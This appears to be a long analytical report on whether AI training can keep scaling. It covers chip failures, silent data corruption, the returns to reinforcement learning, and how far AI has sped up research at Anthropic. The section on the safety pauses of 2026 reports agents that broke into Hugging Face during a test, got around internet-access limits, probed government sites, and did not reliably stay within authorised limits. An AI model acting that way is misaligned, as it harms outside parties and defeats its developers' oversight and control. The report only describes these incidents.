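| Beam | 6,144 GPUs | 77%, or 92% after fixes |
| Meta, calculated from one test | 98,000 GPUs | 80% |

Productive time is different from utilisation, because a chip can train all day at only 40% of its peak speed. The companies use different hardware and may count lost time differently. *FailBench* (2026), a proposal for a common test, notes that no published study had compared the main recovery methods on the same cluster with the same failures. The figures show that runs on tens of thousands of chips can lose less than 10% of their time, but they don't show which recovery method is best.

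### Errors that nobody notices

Engineers soon notice a chip that crashes, but they may miss one that gives a wrong answer and keeps running, a fault called silent data corruption. When the chips combine their gradients, the error can spread to every copy of the model. Restarting from the last checkpoint may not help, since the checkpoint can already contain the error.

Google's engineers expected such errors to affect training every week or two at the scale of their first Gemini models, according to *Gemini* (2023). On about 32,000 GPUs, Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers, after investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped to values above ten million.

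Developers can repair the damage from silent data corruption if they catch it early. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that faults could cause brief jumps in a model's error or lasting changes in its weights. They limited the harm by repeating the latest training step whenever a detector flagged a suspicious update, but the largest model they tested had only 1.3 billion weights.

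Catching the errors is harder. Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds only 70% of cases in ByteDance's clusters. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that caught 71% of deliberately introduced faults in one small model and 63% in another, but fewer than half of those that altered only ten numbers. The detector raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps, and a false alarm only requires repeating a step.

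Google's newest training chip, Ironwood, has some built-in checks. When some circuits would otherwise be idle, the chip repeats randomly chosen calculations and compares the results. Jouppi and colleagues say this doesn't slow training and has exposed faulty chips that passed every other test.

Many small errors may be harmless, since training already tolerates the rounding errors of 8-bit arithmetic. But published counts include only detected errors, so nobody knows how many remain in finished models, and the evidence that larger runs will stay reliable is weakest on this point.

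### What reinforcement learning and agents add

RL demands more from the machines around the GPUs. A model learning to program needs test environments, which are isolated computer systems where it can edit files and run code. CPUs run these environments while the GPUs generate text.

Reflection AI trained its Beam model with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for four weeks. The model made over 100 million attempts at tasks, or about 41 per second. If each attempt kept an environment open for ten minutes, about 25,000 environments would be open at once. If each used four processor cores, they would need about 1,040 servers with 96 cores each. At the prices Lockwood quotes, those servers would cost less than 4% as much as 1,300 servers with eight H100s each. If attempts started at the same rate but lasted 100 minutes, the processor servers would cost 35% as much as the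 GPU servers, so long-running agents could make ordinary processors a substantial expense.

Every environment also needs files, but many attempts use the same ones, so servers can keep copies and avoid most of the traffic. Without those copies, sending 2 gigabytes for each attempt would take about 80 gigabytes per second, over 6,000 times the rate at which Llama 3.1 405B read its training text.

Agents also accumulate a large key-value cache. While an agent waits for a program to finish, the developer can keep the cache in scarce high-bandwidth memory, move it to cheaper storage, or delete it and recalculate it later. Recalculating the cache for 100,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V3 would take an H100 about a minute and a half at 35% utilisation. Fetching the same 7-gigabyte cache over a 50-gigabyte-per-second network card would take 0.14 seconds, so storing it saves a lot of GPU time.

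The caches of 25,000 paused agents would fill only 175 terabytes. A service with ten million conversations, each with a cache of the same size, would need 70 petabytes, twice the total capacity of the drives in the servers of Lynn's 9,216-chip cluster. Serving agents could therefore strain storage much more than training them does.

The memory shortage makes both DRAM and solid-state drives more expensive. Test environments and checkpoints held in memory use ordinary DRAM, which competes with HBM for wafers, and some of the same manufacturers make the flash memory in the drives. But the drives are a small part of a cluster's cost. Lynn's clusters have 3.84 terabytes of flash per GPU inside their servers. At an assumed $500 per terabyte, that would cost about $1,900, compared with $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. A developer could easily pay double for the drives, although their late delivery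 could still delay a cluster.

Failures matter less in RL than in pre-training, because a broken group of chips loses only its own unfinished attempts. The exception is when an agent has worked on a task for hours, so developers may need to save its files and conversation as well as the model.

### What a much larger run would lose

The run forecast for 2030 needs the equivalent of 24 million H100s. If each new chip did the work of ten H100s, the run would use 2.4 million chips, and at Llama 3's failure rate one would fail every 76 seconds. Even a 30-second pause after each failure would waste about 40% of the run's time. The other chips would have to keep working while engineers or software dealt with each failure.

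The missing chips themselves would be a small loss of computing capacity. If each failure put a group of 8,192 chips out of action for ten minutes, about eight of the 293 groups, or 3% of the cluster, would be missing at any moment. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo is designed for this situation, and it stayed productive 88% of the time in a simulation with a failure every 26 seconds.

If that method does not work for frontier-sized models, developers have other options that require more computation. *SPARe* (2026) simulates clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs with frequent failures and slow restarts. With checkpoints alone, training made almost no progress. When groups of chips also did some of one another's work, so that one group could cover for another that failed, the simulated cluster was available more than 90% of the time, but this took two to three times as much computation.

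Failures are therefore more likely to make larger runs expensive than to stop them. When training compute grows fivefold a year, being productive only 88% of the time sets growth back by about one month, and Meta's 80% sets it back by less than two. Doing two to three times the computation would set it back by five to eight months.

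## Whether more computing still yields more capable models

Developers have reason to solve network and storage problems only if larger training runs still produce better models. Lockwood, who helped design Microsoft's training clusters, doubts that they do. He argued this in a short conference talk, published in May 2026 as *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026).

### GPT-4.5 and the case against giant clusters

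Lockwood's main example is GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 as a successor to GPT-4. It cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, the company's ordinary model. In April, OpenAI announced that it would shut GPT-4.5 down in July. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had come out a few months before GPT-4.5 and impressed people far more. He concludes that "AI doesn't need bigger supercomputers to build better models anymore".

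He told his audience that the talk mixed fact, extrapolation and opinion, and left them to decide which was which. The table sorts his main claims, using prices from *GPT 4.5*, a page of Lockwood's notes.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o | List prices of $75 and $5 per million input tokens. For output tokens the ratio was 10 |
| One copy of GPT-4.5 needed about 120 GPUs | An assumption that OpenAI made the same profit margin on both models and ran GPT-4o on one eight-GPU server |
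| OpenAI trained o1 on a smaller, older machine | The release dates, and the lack of any announcement of a second giant cluster |
| Developers now train for hours or days instead of months | Data on a couple of dozen training runs |
| Companies are still building giant clusters mostly because of sunk costs | His opinion |

The comparison with o1 leaves out most of the computing used to make o1. OpenAI made o1 by applying RL to a pre-trained model, and the RL probably added only about 1% to the total. Lockwood's notes also quote OpenAI's chief system architect, who said that no single cluster had enough computing for GPT-4.5, so the company trained it on several. The absence of a second giant cluster is therefore weak evidence about which machines trained o1.

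Shorter training runs don't necessarily use less computing. Lockwood points out that a run lasting a month on 10,000 GPUs takes three days on 100,000, with the same total computing. Three days on 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation would provide about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one fifty-fifth of what Grok 4 used. Frontier developers had been lengthening their runs, which Epoch AI finds accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Lockwood, who now works for the storage company VAST, doesn't name the developers whose runs he examined, and they may be far from the frontier.

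Sunk costs could explain why Microsoft finished a site it bought in 2023, but they don't explain why AI companies are now signing contracts for memory to be delivered in 2027 and 2028.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller

Lockwood is right that OpenAI changed course. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less computing in its final training run than GPT-4.5. The new reasoning methods had made it possible to cut pre-training tenfold. In an Epoch AI illustration that uses round numbers, this lowers the cost of training a model from $202 million to $22 million.

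OpenAI could have applied those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But experiments on a model that size are slow and expensive, good post-training data takes time to collect, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, so OpenAI applied the methods to a smaller model first.

Epoch AI expected this opportunity to be brief. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training compute started at 1% of pre-training compute, the two would be equal after eight months, and further growth would then raise the total cost of a model. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of text or RL tasks.

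No published data show whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fulfilled that prediction. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed the year-old Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so it is unclear whether runs have stopped growing or companies have kept larger ones secret. Projecting from earlier trends, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Grok 3 was the first model known to pass that level, in February 2025.

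Companies' own statements suggest that they are still scaling up. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that the company has larger models in development and claims that its new pre-training method can match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing. In August, Meta said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for a later version, according to Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

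### Capabilities since then

Models have kept improving at about the same pace. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best score was 154.7 in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026, and another edition of the index gives it 167. That is a gain of 15 or 16 points a year, slightly more than the annual gain of about 14 since September 2024.

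The gains vary by field. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but its software engineering score of 164 was below that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

The index can't show how much of this progress came from larger training runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, yet the best score on the index rose from about 126 to 150. Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4, did not clearly beat its rivals. This supports Lockwood's view that the size of the final training run is a poor guide to quality. But OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development rose over the same period, and developers used much of that computing to find the better methods.

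### What pre-training still buys

GPT-4.5 may have improved about as much as the trend in earlier models would suggest, though it disappointed many people. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post on the personal blog tmychow, tests this with eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Meta's methods probably changed little in that time, so the differences between the models come mostly from how much computing was used to train them. The blogger fitted a trend to the models' benchmark scores and found that GPT-4.5, which had ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, was on or above it.

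The test is a little too lenient for GPT-4.5, which came out two years after GPT-4. Epoch AI's central estimate is that two years of better algorithms improve a model as much as a further ninefold increase in computing, so GPT-4.5 should have performed well above a trend based on computing alone.

A model can follow the scaling law and still be a poor product. Ten times the computing may remove only about a tenth of the avoidable error, and customers were paying 10 to 15 times as much per token for GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

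### Whether the text runs out

Larger pre-training runs also need more data. If developers enlarge the model and its data by the same factor, a hundred times the computing requires ten times the text.

The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run forecast for 2030 would use about 820 trillion tokens, 53 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. That is roughly a 75,000-word novel from every person alive. Data sets would have to double each year from 2024 to 2030 to reach that size. They were recently growing faster, at 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, but the amount people write doesn't double every year, and much of it is repetitive or private.

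Epoch AI thinks public text, together with images, video and other data, can support at least a few more years of scaling. It expects good human-written text to become scarce, possibly before 2030, and developers to rely more on synthetic data, which models generate. Synthetic data works best where software can check it. It is harder to know whether a model's essay on history adds anything to the original sources.

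For RL, developers need good tasks more than text, and they can reuse tasks many times. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of practice fixed and varied how often a model saw the same mathematics problems. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 times the model began to overfit, which means it got better at the practice problems and worse at new ones.

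### Ord's case against scaling RL

Developers have recently expanded RL more than any other stage of training, but in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argues that it yields very little for each unit of computing. Ord starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

1. Letting the model reason about 100 times longer raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%.
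2. Using 100 times as much computing for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL.
3. Other researchers estimate that 100 times more training compute is worth about as much as 1,000 times more computing when the model is used. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training.
4. An equal step through RL alone would therefore need about a million times more RL compute.

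The first increases in RL were still good value because developers started with so little of it. The table shows how much each tenfold increase in RL adds to the total cost of training if pre-training stays the same.

| RL compute before the increase, as a share of pre-training | Total training compute after a tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
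| 100% | 5.5 times as much |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times as much |

xAI appears to have reached 100% with Grok 4. Ord thought that other companies were close behind and that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning, but that cheap growth would then be over.

The arithmetic in the table is correct and consistent with Epoch AI's expectation that total training compute would have to start growing again. The figure of a million is much less certain. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing axis of its charts, so Ord had to infer the scale. He found a similar slope in a later chart for o3, but that chart also showed AIME scores. One of the estimates behind the third step dates from 2021, before reasoning models existed. The calculation also assumes that the pre-trained model and the RL method stay the same, but experiments show that both make a large difference.

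### Measured curves for RL

The largest published study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems and measured how many new problems of the same kind they solved. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

**gain = largest possible gain ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ computing)ˢ)**

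The midpoint is the amount of computing that achieves half the possible gain, and s measures how steep the curve is. In one set of experiments, s was about 2. At that value, a run with three times the midpoint achieves 90% of the possible gain and a run with ten times the midpoint achieves 99%, so computing beyond that adds almost nothing.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can reach a ceiling for a given model and method, but developers can raise it in several ways. With one method, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it. A larger model using only a sixth as much RL compute did better than an 8-billion-weight model.

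Khatri and colleagues also showed that RL can be predictable. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly forecast the results up to 100,000. But that forecast covers only a doubling of computing. Grok 4's training used about a thousand times as much computing as the whole run, even after allowing for faster chips.

Reinforcement learning (RL) seems to work better on a better pre-trained model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 36 combinations of pre-training and RL on small models that learned chess from records of human games and then practised on puzzles. Models with more pre-training scored higher after the same amount of RL and improved faster during it. The best share of computing to spend on RL rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. Longer pre-training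 brought the same benefit when a language model with a billion weights learned mathematics.

These results weaken Ord's fourth step, because developers can enlarge both stages, and each makes the other more productive. But both studies used models far smaller than frontier models, and Tan and colleagues found signs of diminishing returns to size. They trained 63 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Larger ones learned more efficiently, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion.

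### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning (RL) teaches a model anything new. If a model solves a problem once in every thousand attempts on average, it has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. RL that raises its success rate to half of its attempts would look like a large improvement, although the model could already find the answer.

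Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after RL on this basis. Most often, the trained model did better on its first attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. It had become more reliable at a narrower range of approaches. But on a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, RL raised the first-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Shen and colleagues similarly found that, on hard chess puzzles, RL led the model to play correct moves it had almost never played before.

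RL can therefore do both, and its value for AGI depends partly on whether skills carry over to other fields. The evidence on this is mixed:

- Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics and found little improvement in programming or science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles.
- Cheng and colleagues gave two families of models the same mathematics problems, and their scores on many other kinds of task moved in opposite directions.
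- Meta reports that Muse Spark improved smoothly with more RL on tasks it had not seen in training. Meta's training was probably much larger and more varied than the academic experiments, but the company chose which results to publish.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for every RL environment. A developer may therefore have to measure the returns from more computing separately for each kind of work. If skills transfer poorly between kinds of work, the developer will also have to build tasks for each, which is difficult for jobs that software can't grade.

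### Longer reasoning

Developers can also use more computing when running a model, by letting it reason for longer. Ord finds that 100 times more reasoning often raises scores on a difficult benchmark from 20% to 80%, although some models level off earlier. He attributes most of the improvement in the first reasoning models to longer reasoning, and argues that reinforcement learning helped mainly by teaching them to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

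A developer pays for training once but for reasoning every time someone asks a question. By Ord's estimates, increasing reinforcement learning (RL) tenfold improves a model about as much as letting it write three times as many reasoning tokens. When RL costs only 1% as much as pre-training, the tenfold increase adds 9% to the cost of training, while the extra tokens triple the cost of every answer that needs reasoning.

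Longer reasoning also takes more time and memory. At 60 tokens per second, a model writes 10,000 tokens in just under three minutes. A million tokens would take more than four and a half hours and, with DeepSeek-V3's compressed attention memory, about 70 gigabytes of storage. That delay may be acceptable for a mathematical proof but not for a customer waiting on the phone.

Developers can reduce the computing or the waiting time that long reasoning requires. Meta penalised Muse Spark during reinforcement learning for thinking too long, and on some tests the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens. Meta also runs several agents on a problem at once, which shortens the wait but still uses a lot of computing.

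Ord worries that once RL becomes too expensive to expand, developers may no longer be able to turn more computing into more intelligence, and will only be able to give models more time to think. The gains of 2026 suggest that this had not happened within a year of his essay, but they don't show how much of the progress came from longer reasoning. That share also affects what companies should build, because many separate clusters can serve reasoning models and generate attempts for RL. Lockwood could therefore be right that one giant machine matters less while the industry's total need for chips keeps growing.

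### The safety pauses of 2026

Some developers also paused some training in 2026 for reasons unrelated to hardware or diminishing returns. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company then paused RL training for two weeks on models intended for release and held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

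OpenAI went further in September, pausing training of its latest models after another agent got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

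If no much larger model appears in 2027, that would be weak evidence of a hardware limit or of Dettmers's claim that scaling is ending, because the pauses could also explain it. The pauses don't show that the delayed runs would have succeeded, either. Better evidence would come from a developer that completed a much larger run and published a result well below the earlier trend, or from companies that did not pause but still couldn't get enough chips to work together.

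## How much AI has sped up its own development so far

AI already does some of the research behind better training methods, so it may have produced some of the progress of 2026. Published figures for the speed-up range from 52-fold on one programming task to roughly twofold for a whole company. These figures are compatible because AI speeds up some parts of the work far more than others.

### Faster training code

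Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

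The test stayed the same, so the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that the models improved at this kind of work. But the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the original code was. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code for frontier training runs, which leaves much less room for improvement. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up. Anthropic also designed and ran the test itself, and the human figure doesn't show how much a person could speed up the code with a month instead of a day.

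### Chip code, data centres and chip design

Models also write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a GPU. Together AI says existing models do this well with guidance from engineers, but gives no measurement of the time saved or the speed gained.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each version with automatic tests, and builds on the best ones. Google has used it to improve the program that assigns jobs in its data centres, kernels used in training Gemini, and a circuit for its TPUs. Improvements to working systems are better evidence than a test on a small model, though Google measured these itself.

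AlphaChip, an older Google system, has a more disputed record. It uses reinforcement learning to arrange the large blocks of a chip, which affects the chip's wiring, speed and power use. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it produced layouts in hours that were as good as those that took engineers months. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce this and found that older methods and commercial software often did better. Google replied that the researchers had skipped the system's training on earlier chips and used too little computing power. Google says it has used AlphaChip for several generations of TPU, so the method is good enough for real products. The dispute is about how much it adds to the automatic layout tools chip designers already had. Layout is also only one stage of design, and a manufacturer still has to make and test the chip.

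### What a faster part is worth

A large gain on one task can make little difference to a project. Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law. If a task takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)**

Suppose optimising training code takes 5 hours of a 100-hour project. A 52-fold speed-up cuts those 5 hours to about 6 minutes. The other 95 hours remain, so the project takes 4.9% less time, close to the 5% it would save if the task were instant.

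| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share becomes 4 times as fast | 52 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 15 | 20 |

To double its pace with AI, a company has to speed up at least half of its work. After that, its pace depends far more on how much work AI doesn't speed up than on how fast AI does the rest.

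Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on a study that Anthropic published in October, says that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the same study found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Less time is wasted than this figure suggests, because one person can run several agents at once, but a faster model would not shorten the wait. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

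The formula can also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If experiments become much easier to run, a team may run twenty instead of debating which one to run.

### More code and happier programmers

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. By September the share had passed 90%, according to a stock-market filing that Rai describes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

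The amount of code has grown even more. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The filing puts the average for the third quarter at more than 45 times. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because a few heavy users can raise an average. But no other measure of Anthropic's progress rose nearly sixfold in a quarter, which suggests that the volume of code has become a poor measure of useful work. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

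When AI makes coding easier, engineers produce code that wouldn't have been worth writing by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic benefited from the fixes, but they didn't save it four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that even after allowing for such effects, eight times as much code implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive. His estimate depends on standard economic assumptions about how people respond when something takes less effort.

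Staff give higher figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, users of the company's strongest internal model put the gain at about 12 times on average.

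There are good reasons to discount these answers. Anthropic expected the true figure in March to be somewhat lower, and cited METR's research showing that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and criticised its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that Mythos made staff about 1.55 times as fast overall, and 1.75 times as fast at research engineering.

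If staff did about 55% of the company's work 12 times as fast and nothing else changed, the company as a whole would move only about twice as fast.

### Whole research projects

A research project also requires someone to choose a question, design experiments and decide what the results mean. Anthropic's most striking result in this area comes from AI safety research on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored solutions from 0%, where the strong model learned no more than the weak one could teach it directly, to 100%, where it did as well as if people had given it the correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week, while a group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

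The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents also worked roughly ten times as many hours as two people do in a week. More importantly, the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents were very good at raising the score, but it was an imperfect measure of what Anthropic wanted.

Another test examined judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, showed various models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment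 were equally common, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would beat the researcher 42% of the time. Such a model might be useful for a second opinion, but it would be a worse choice than the researcher to run the project.

Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, although experienced people can solve them in hours or days.

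### Who leads the work

Anthropic has begun publishing an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without people. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

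The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from about 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. Anthropic bases these figures on internal documents and Slack messages, and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude completed its 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because people have to check its work.

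OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. The claim relies on OpenAI's own measurements. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued the same month, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. Both claims could be true, because a system may become able to do short, clear tasks without getting better at the messier problems researchers face.

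These measures are hard to compare across companies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that researchers have no agreed standard for measuring automation and that each developer reports different statistics.

### The pace of a whole company

A better measure is how fast a company's models improve. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that an unpublished version of the report was less definite. That version gave a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR later calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. Readers of the public version would have been too confident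 that the company was well short of doubling its pace.

METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR studied Anthropic's internal data on computing, hiring and test scores, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the estimates as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

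| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

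METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure across all developers is lower. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make Anthropic's later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the lower figure would be misleading.

Public data show much less acceleration, as the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen only slightly faster in 2026 than before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that anyone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The two indices may also test different skills. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's has more programming and agent tasks, while top scores on Epoch AI's depend mostly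 on mathematics. He gives Anthropic's index more weight because programming matters more for AI research. But programming is also easy to test with tasks that software can check, and METR warns that an index of such tasks may exaggerate overall improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes would have shown other developers how to go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it told investors in its filing that internal use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development". METR took no payment, though it used free access to Claude for its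 analysis. Its estimate is the best available, but it depends on METR's judgement of data that few others have seen.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring or better data. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. If compute kept growing at its old rate, better methods, data and code must account for the whole increase. If these used to provide half of Anthropic's progress, they would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

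METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Applying the same share to the figure for all developers gives about 1.3 times. Most of AI's contribution came from people using it as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

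These gains aren't yet large enough for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that since coding agents arrived, each extra point on Epoch AI's index has made AI research about 9% more productive. They calculate that each point would have to add at least 15% for progress to keep speeding up without more people or computing. If models gain 15 points in a year, 9% a point compounds to 3.6 times the productivity, and 15% to about eight times. The 9% estimate may be too high because it relies partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, but they also find that the gain per point has been rising. They published in September, before METR's report.

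METR found no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times over 11 weeks. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

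## Whether automated researchers can do without more computing power

Anthropic sped up while it was still adding chips. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, AI progress would keep accelerating even without new chips. The main objection to this possibility is that research takes experiments as well as ideas. A researcher who thinks of a better training method has to train a model to find out whether it works. If a company had a million automated researchers and the same chips as before, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

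### What companies spend on experiments

Experiments already use far more computing than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $500 million on the final training runs of released models, about a tenth of its spending on computing for research and development. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and basic research.

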